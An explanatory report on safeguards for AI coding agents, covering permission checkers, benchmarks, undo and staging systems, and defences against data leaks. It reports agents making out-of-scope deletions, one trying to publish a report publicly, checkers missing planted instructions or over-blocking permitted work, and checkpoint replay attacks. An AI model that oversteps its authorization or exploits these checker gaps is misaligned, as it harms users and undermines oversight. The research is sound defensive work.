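At those rates, the share of blocks that are correct depends on how common harmful actions are. If an agent proposes 10,000 permitted actions and 20 harmful ones, the checker blocks 40 permitted actions and about 17 harmful ones and lets about 3 harmful ones through, so about 29% of its blocks are correct. If the agent proposed 200 harmful actions instead, about 81% of the same checker's blocks would be correct. Anyone reading a log of blocked actions should therefore not assume that the agent kept trying to do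 harm.

The 40 mistakes are tolerable because refusals go back to the agent, which usually tries again, whereas a prompt would have interrupted a person. The misses matter more. In most of those Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, if a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the checker might treat that as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but every version did more harm than good.

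More recent work has improved the checker in other ways. Working with Anthropic, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or contained unsaved work. Across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had held back, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a separate evaluation of planted instructions, and added rules on data sharing.

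Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Ordinary commands aimed at the wrong objects

Commands to cancel job 4812 and job 4819 look much alike. If the first job belongs to the user and the second to a colleague, only the first command is within the authorization scope, but the wording of the commands doesn't show this.

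In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark for this problem. It has 128 requests for routine operations work: cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting stored files and removing branches. The requests range from exact ("cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") to vague ("my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention"). Some name one object, and others cover a range of objects, only some of which the agent may change. Each request has a reference answer that lists the permitted objects.

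In tasks run in April 2026, Claude Code in auto mode attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were out of scope, and 115 of those went ahead, a miss rate of 81.0%. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%.

Some of the misses never reached the checker. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those edits were out of scope. This happened partly because the simulated systems kept their records in project files, so an agent that could not find the usual deletion command edited the records instead. Most production services do not store records this way, but teams that manage servers through configuration files face a similar risk.

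Of the 160 actions the checker did review, it allowed 64 of the 91 that were out of scope (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 that were permitted (31.9%). It seemed to react to how sweeping or risky a command looked. Moving the same work from a low-impact setting to a high-impact one reduced the overall miss rate from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised the false-block rate from 9.2% to 34.8%. The checker became more cautious overall but not much better at telling the user's objects from other people's.

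Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus to label the actions, and a person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with its labels on 44. They tested one agent model and one product, as it was in April.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They labelled actions with a program that compares each target with the reference answer, without using a model's judgement. They counted only actions that reached a checker, which excludes unreviewed file edits. They also had Codex seek approval for changes inside its sandbox, which its reviewer would not normally check.

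| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

A useful checker blocks out-of-scope actions much more often than authorized ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones. The other two checkers blocked a slightly larger share of authorized actions than of out-of-scope ones. None of these differences was statistically significant, so there was no good evidence that the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart on these tasks.

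Yang and colleagues then tried the obvious fixes on the recorded actions, without executing them again. With a stronger model from the same vendor, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 at Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 at Qwen Code. At Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

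More context did not reduce misses either. Yang and colleagues ran nine models, with ten settings in all, through the same checking procedure and pooled the results. The miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% when they added tool output, and 59% when they also added facts such as each object's owner. Those facts did reduce false blocks, from 25% to 16%.

### Why Anthropic's results and the independent ones differ

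| Study | What the checker judged | Miss rate | False-block rate | Who ran and paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach; 10,000 staff tool calls | 17% | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not measured | Anthropic, which hired testers through a research vendor |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 253 actions from deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | 20% | Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich |
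| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code only | 76 actions from the same requests | 54% | 37% | Researchers at four universities |

The actions themselves explain the gap in miss rates more simply than the evaluators' interests do. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low miss rate, and researchers who set out to stress-test a product have some interest in a high one. Neither university paper names a funder in its main text.

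The August experiment used commands that a checker can recognize as dangerous from the text alone, whatever the user asked for. The commands in AmPermBench were ordinary and were wrong only because they affected the wrong job, branch or file. A checker can therefore be very good at catching the first kind and poor at catching the second.

The March cases fall somewhere in between. They were real, but they entered the test set only because somebody noticed them. If an agent deletes the wrong person's file in a session that nobody reviews, the error never enters the test set. The 17% may therefore be too low for such errors.

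AmPermBench is misleading in the other direction as a guide to daily use, because its designers deliberately put permitted and forbidden objects next to each other. Most real tool calls are not close to such a boundary, which also helps explain why the false-block rates are as far apart as 0.4% and 37%. Ji and colleagues say that their rate and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. A user's miss rate depends on how often requests are ambiguous and how many objects within the agent's reach belong to someone else, and none of the four studies measured that mix.

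### Stating the authorization scope

Many of the errors in these studies started with an unclear request. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks with approval prompts switched off. The versions differed in how clearly the instruction specified the operation, its target and the environment. When agents acted, they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. They changed the wrong thing mainly because the instruction described the target vaguely. Making the consequences look more serious did little to stop agents from acting.

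Yang and colleagues found the same problem with checkers. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their study, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker that, so calling the approval a checker's error is a little harsh. A strict checker could have refused because the request was vague, but it would also have refused many authorized actions.

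Yang and colleagues therefore added one sentence to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions. For the file cleanup, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to both the user, alex, and the auth component. It did not list the permitted files.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
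|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs from the earlier results because the checkers judged the actions again, and their answers vary each time. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The fall to 2 is well below that range.

Adding the sentence lowered both error rates, which moving a cutoff cannot do. The sentence gave the checkers information that distinguished the two groups. Neither a stronger model nor more context had done this.

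Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues had all three agents repeat the 128 tasks with the sentence included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

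However, the sentences came from the benchmark's reference answers, so they were complete and correct. Real users forget things and may not know who owns every file. Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or mistaken statements, or attackers. Their results show how well checkers and agents do when somebody has already worked out the scope, which is often the hard part.

Some errors remained even then. To judge a command that cancels a job by number, the checker needs the job owner's identity, which may appear only in the output of an earlier search. In the common procedure, checkers with the scope but no tool output still missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the output. This is a problem for auto mode, because Anthropic withholds tool output to protect the checker from planted instructions. The harness could look up the owner and pass only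 that fact to the checker.

Codex had a different weakness. Its reviewer separately rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A checker that treats the scope as a firm limit would have blocked those 16 too.

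*SudoBench* (2026) is further evidence that stating permissions doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. It tested ten models on pairs of requests, one permitted and one forbidden. When the models weren't given the information that distinguishes the two, they handled both correctly in 5.8% of pairs. On one family of tasks, information about the session's permissions raised the figure from 4.9% to 51.8%. Some models refused permitted requests just because the data looked sensitive.

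Standing rules benefit from the same kind of precision. A rule against permanently deleting data leaves unclear whether moving a file to the trash counts. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, compared one-sentence rules with versions that added examples of what each rule did and did not cover. The longer versions caught more violations on all 23 models tested and reduced false alarms on 21. With the longer versions, one model, Jev 1.14, caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. AI models wrote and labelled the test cases, and Beno's company makes a product of this type.

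Users can state a task's scope in the request, in standing rules or by answering a question. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is uncertain, though they did not measure how often that would interrupt people. Auto mode, by contrast, currently encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A plan that lists the objects the agent will change could be a reasonable compromise, since users already challenge plans.

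### Checking what a command does

Even a complete scope does not help a checker that cannot tell what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a rebuild command that removes only temporary files in one project but also deletes the source code in another, although the user made the same request in both.

Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model then receives a short report of these effects and decides whether they fit the task. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

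Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a tool that was actually harmless.

| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
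| Caper's model, with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the model could reduce harm only by blocking most of the safe tasks too. With the report, it allowed less harm and blocked fewer safe tasks. Wu and colleagues at Singapore Management University designed the test around the weakness that Caper addresses, so auto mode's 62.7% is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. The gap was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks written by other researchers, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper.

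Caper's approval step took a median of 3.2 seconds, about as long as the same model needed without the report. The bigger constraint is that the trial run actually executes the command. Caper can undo changes to files in its own container, but it can't take back a request that has reached another company's server, so it cuts off the network. If PocketOS had been using Caper, the report would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, and the model would have had to judge the deletion from the command and the attempted connection, without seeing the command's effect.

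## Making actions reversible: staging, snapshots and backups

People and automated checkers both let some harmful actions through. These mistakes do much less harm when the operator can undo the action, and an agent whose actions are reversible can also work with fewer interruptions. But an undo command alone does not make an action reversible.

### What an undo requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring exactly the state that existed before an action:

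- A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the whole earlier state.
- The agent's operator can write that state back with the access they already have, without help from anyone else.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

If an agent overwrites a paragraph in a private file and the operator has a saved copy, all three conditions hold. If the agent has also emailed the new paragraph to a customer, the operator can restore the file but cannot erase what the customer learned from the email.

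When the operator cannot restore the exact earlier state, they may still be able to compensate by taking another action that leads to an acceptable state. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money, but the customer went without it for a while, and both transactions stay on the record. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if the cost has a known limit and the operator accepts the remaining difference. That difference can be trivial. In SQLite, a common database program, creating a certain kind of table and then deleting it leaves an empty internal table behind.

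### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing | Viewing the changes prepared for the next save in Git, a version-control program | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Saving those changes to Git's history | Act, then tell the user |
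| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the changes prepared for the next save in Git | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Running a command that changes data in a database | Never act without explicit authorization |

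The classifier is an ordinary program with no model in it. It looks up the tool in a registry, checks the inputs and assigns the class of the most serious effect. It assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognize. By default, the harness asks the user about R2, R3 and R4 calls and applies the user's existing permissions to the rest.

Preparation can lower an action's class. The database tool in the last row makes its changes permanent before it returns, so a later "rollback" command does nothing. If the harness saves the affected values first and can write them back, the operator can treat the call as R1. Sending information to outsiders stays at R4 because no backup can reverse it.

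The classes describe recovery and say nothing about severity. An airline may refund a wrongly cancelled flight, but the passenger still misses the wedding.

### How reliable the labels are

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. It labels 333 of them R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are therefore irreversible by default.

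MCP also lets a tool's maker attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from the registry's classes for 118 of them (24.5%). The hints were stricter for 85 tools and more lenient for 33. For 20 tools, an operator relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry requires. Some disagreement was unavoidable because no combination of hints translates into R2.

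The registry may be wrong in many of these cases. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 got a stricter class and 6 got a more lenient one. The sample was chosen to include many tools from the harder classes, and weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

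The disagreement was greatest for R1, where a mistake matters a lot because the agent may change something before telling anyone. Of the 31 tools the registry classed as R1, Sufi agreed on only 1 and gave the other 30 a stricter class.

The registry labels saving to Git's history as R1, and the documented undo usually works. But testing showed that when the save completes a merge of two lines of work, the undo restores the files and loses Git's record that a merge was in progress. The class can also depend on the user's software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox restored the text but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a richer editor.

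### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also worked out what their system would have done in 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in what an agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

Waghmare and Sufi's system includes a session guard that, once an agent has read any data, treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. An attack had succeeded in 47 of the recorded runs, and they could link it to a particular action in 29 of these.

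| Rule for asking the user | Attack actions that would trigger a request | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Every action that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple write rule, with only nine more requests. It caught all 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This precaution is sensible because an agent can put private data in the address it visits. However, when Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 attack actions. The improvement therefore came from one decision about web pages and is weak evidence for the five classes as a whole.

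The recordings also do not show how many attacks the guard would have prevented, because a request for approval helps only if the user refuses, and users often approve. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that they have not shown that the labels are accurate across the registry or that the system reduces harm in real use.

### Staging changes until the user accepts them

After studying 290 misuse reports, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that makes file changes reversible without requiring anyone to predict which commands are dangerous. It stages an agent's changes, which means it keeps them separate from the real data until someone accepts them.

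1. The agent runs its commands on what looks like the user's normal set of files. When a command changes, deletes or renames something, YoloFS records the change separately and shows the agent the new version. The real files stay as they were.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
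4. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and commits them to the real files, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

Once a command has read a secret, no snapshot can undo that, so YoloFS has rules for individual files and folders. By default, it asks the user before a command can read from their home folder.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted two documents and rewrote two source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it inspected the program before running it and asked the user about it.

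With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks without being told to look for it. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent treated this as part of deployment. The real files were still intact, so the user could have rejected the changes.

It is unknown whether a human user would have done so, because a program played the user's part in these tests. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. After a long session on a large project, the final review might list hundreds of changed files, and people who approve commands without reading them may well approve that list without reading it either.

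On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Average interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 with YoloFS. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. The YoloFS figure includes permission requests but not the final review, so it somewhat understates the user's work.

YoloFS stages only changes to files, so it could not have held back the PocketOS deletion.

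### Dry runs and waiting periods

Some tools offer a dry run, which reports what an action would do without doing it. Waghmare and Sufi confirmed in two tests that the preview mode of a file-editing tool left the file unchanged. Their classifier can give a preview a lower class than a real edit, but only if the call explicitly requests the preview. The absence of a dangerous word is not enough, because a database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can still run a function that changes something.

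A dry run is only as reliable as the tool that provides it, and the data may change before the real run. Many scripts have no preview mode, but staging works for them because it records what they actually did.

With soft deletion, a service hides deleted data but keeps it for a waiting period (48 hours at Railway, for example). This delay protects against an agent only if the agent cannot end it early. In the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asked Railway in August 2026 to delete a volume immediately, and Railway's automated support replied that nobody could shorten the waiting period.

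Other services are less strict. Roboflow makes software for training image-recognition models, and its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days, with separate controls over who can delete and restore them. Users can also empty the trash immediately, so an agent with permission to do that could still destroy the data.

Waiting periods can be inconvenient. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer could not redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. A waiting period may also end before users notice the harm. Most users in Zhong and colleagues' reports noticed it immediately, but in about one in ten cases where the timing was known, they found out only later.

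Recovery can fail even within the recovery period. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer reported that Railway listed a deleted volume as ready after they reattached it, but the volume was still due for deletion and they could not open the files. Operators should therefore practise the whole recovery on disposable data.

### Backups outside the agent's reach

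As the PocketOS case showed, a backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete or overwrite it. Git's history often doesn't meet this condition. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps the history in an ordinary folder inside the project, where an agent can delete it along with everything else. Git also leaves out files that the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. It is safer to have a separate account write the backups to separate storage and to keep that account's password away from the agent.

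The backup also has to work. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. The agent had access to the production server, according to the newspaper's account, which Tom's Hardware repeated in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

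*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. Nobody else appears to have investigated, so the incident should not count as an agent failure unless better evidence emerges.

Regardless of who deleted the files, the backup had failed and only the raw footage survived. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, reports that editors had to rebuild every episode and that TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. *Aftonbladet* put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). A trial restore might have revealed the backup fault before the finished edit was lost.

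A harness can check for a backup automatically. In Waghmare and Sufi's system, an operator can use a saved copy as grounds for treating an edit as R1 only if the harness confirms that the copy exists before the edit runs. In tests where no copy was available, the system went back to R4 and withheld the edit. It is harder to confirm that someone can restore the copy.

### Restoring old data can erase newer work

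Suppose an agent makes a bad edit to a shared file on Monday and a colleague adds a paragraph on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the operator restores the copy saved before the agent's edit, which removes both the bad edit and the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit. Each result below was the same for all four files they tested.

| Method | Nobody edited the file afterwards | Someone edited another paragraph | Someone edited the same line |
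|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the whole saved file | Restores the file | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if the file has not changed since | Restores the file | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Remove only the agent's change | Restores the file | Removes the agent's change and keeps the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone |

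The third method did best, but it needs the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. When the edits overlap, a person has to decide.

The same problem arises in databases. In one test, the agent created a table and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but also destroyed the new row. A recovery test that only compares the result with the original state would pass, so operators need to check separately that later work has survived. The tests made one change at a time and did not cover someone saving a file during a restore.

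Staging avoids part of this problem. YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files, so discarding a session doesn't affect those files or any work done on them in the meantime.

### Restarting an agent can repeat a payment

Many harnesses save checkpoints of an agent's progress so that it can resume after a crash. A checkpoint restores what the agent knew at that moment, but it cannot reverse what the agent has since done on other companies' systems. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how this can lead to a double payment:

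1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the payment.
3. The agent contacts a receipt service, which returns a faulty reply and crashes the agent. Bob controls this service and may have done it on purpose.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint, so the agent has no record of having paid.
5. The agent sends the payment again with a new reference number, and Bob receives $1,000.

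Banks and other services use reference numbers to catch duplicate requests. This works when a program retries with the same number, but a language model may generate a different one each time. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 runs that were restored and in none of the 10 that weren't. They also surveyed 12 software frameworks for building agents and found none that guaranteed each action would happen only once.

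A restored checkpoint can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use code. An employee could let the agent use the code, rewind the agent to just before it did so, and direct it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used codes.

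Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions that survives the restore. After a restart, a model would compare each new call with the log. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would receive the old result instead of running the call again. If the recipient or amount had changed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They have not built or tested this defence, and the model making the comparison could be wrong. For payments, it might be simpler for the harness to create the reference number and store it outside the checkpoint, so that a retry uses the same number.

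### Going back or refusing in advance

The AgentRewind system lets an agent return to an earlier point if its work goes badly, while the POLAR system blocks any action it cannot find a way to reverse.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's files and conversation history to the same checkpoint, then adds a short note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a separate test on 50 runs that had already failed, agents with AgentRewind rescued 30%, compared with 8% for agents that carried on without it.

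When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rollback. This may be because the agent no longer knew about file changes that were still in place.

AgentRewind's developers built the 82-task benchmark themselves, and it includes many operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, which favours a system that can. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the 82-task test, a checking program told the agent when its work was wrong. An agent without that feedback may not rewind when it should. AgentRewind cannot undo anything outside the project folder, so an agent that rewinds past a payment could still pay twice.

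POLAR relies on a handwritten catalogue of which tools can reverse which others. Before each call that changes data, it looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the change and scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. It blocks the call if it finds no sequence or the score is below 0.80.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested *POLAR* with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 points for four of the six models on airline tasks, but fell for five of the six on retail tasks, by as much as 0.24. In the retail tests, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

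Even the airline gains are weak evidence for the method. Kang and colleagues also tested POLAR limited to exact inverses. The airline catalogue has none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may score better just because it changes less. The task score also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

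The retail results suggest that when an action has no undo, it is better for the agent to ask the user than to refuse outright. Kang and colleagues wrote a version of POLAR that asks for confirmation, but their surviving records are too incomplete to show how well it performed.

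## Preventing data from reaching the wrong place

Data exposure is the delivery of information to a person, place or service not entitled to it. If an agent publishes a private file, no backup can undo the exposure, because the operator can't know who has already copied the file. Controls against exposure therefore have to work before the data leaves.

Data exposure is also hard to spot by checking one action at a time. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. An agent might do this when a salesperson asks it to prepare material for a client meeting.

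1. The agent searches the company drive and opens a price list that only the sales team may read. The user is on the sales team, so this is fine.
2. It copies the price list into a shared folder, next to some harmless slides.
3. The client cannot open the folder, so the agent creates a link that works for anyone.

The command in the third step names only the folder. A checker that examines only this command cannot detect that the folder contains the price list or that the list was restricted.

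An agent can send data to the wrong place even when no attacker is involved. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the attempt.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Attackers add a second route to exposure. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all three of the following:

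- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

If an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send messages out, an instruction planted in that content can make it collect the data and send it to an attacker. This combination is easy to create by accident. An ordinary email assistant reads private messages, receives mail from strangers and sends replies. Even an agent whose only outside access is reading web pages can leak data by including it in the addresses it requests.

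Willison's advice is to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar advice into a design rule: until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session. Meta defines the third more broadly, as the ability to change something or communicate externally. For the email assistant, a developer could remove one property in any of these ways:

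- The assistant reads only messages from trusted senders.
- It runs in a test environment with no private data.
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change its combination of capabilities partway through a task. It might research a topic on the web with no access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. A planted instruction could still be in its prompt, but the agent could not send anything out.

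Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. It doesn't stop planted instructions from entering the prompt or distorting an answer.

The Rule of Two has two weaknesses. Many useful assistants need all three properties, and for these Meta falls back on supervision, such as human approval, which users often give without reading the request. The rule also addresses only attacks, and Meta says it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The agent that shared the price list had private data and could send it out, but it had read nothing untrusted, so it leaked the file while complying with the rule.

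### Labelling data and checking the destination

Information-flow control is more selective. It lets an agent keep all three properties but checks where each piece of data came from and where it is going. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses it.

1. **Label the data.** Each item that a tool returns gets two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the item.
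2. **Carry the labels along.** Anything made from several items gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both: {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.
3. **Check each call before it runs.** The harness compares the labels with a policy. A confidentiality policy allows data to go out only if every recipient is on its list of readers. An integrity policy allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced it.

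With this system, the copied price list would keep its "sales team only" label. Anyone can open a public link, so the harness would block the command to create one, even though the command doesn't refer to the file.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies the same idea to private records. An operator registers each record with its owner and permitted recipients. Ordinary code inspects every outgoing call, so an attacker who fools the model still has to get past the code.

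The second step is difficult when a language model combines the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a model an open problem. Nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a given sentence, so the output has to take the labels of everything in the prompt. Once an agent reads one email from a stranger, the harness must treat all the agent's later decisions as untrusted, and an integrity policy will block most of the useful ones.

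### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two models to guard against planted instructions. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe how it works. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but cannot change the program. A planted instruction cannot add a step because the model that writes the program never receives it.

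An agent can follow a correct plan and still use a harmful value. For example, a user may ask it to pay an invoice on which an attacker has changed the account number. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, so a policy for the payment tool can require that the account number come from a trusted source.

The drawback is that CaMeL fixes its program in advance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, so the agent cannot read a to-do list and then decide how to do each task.

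FIDES is more flexible. It replaces untrusted content with a placeholder, which the main model can pass to a tool without seeing the content. The main model can also have an isolated model answer a question about the content. If the answer can only be yes or no, an attacker has little room to plant an instruction in it. As a last resort, the main model can open the content, but the harness treats the model's later decisions as untrusted.

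Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

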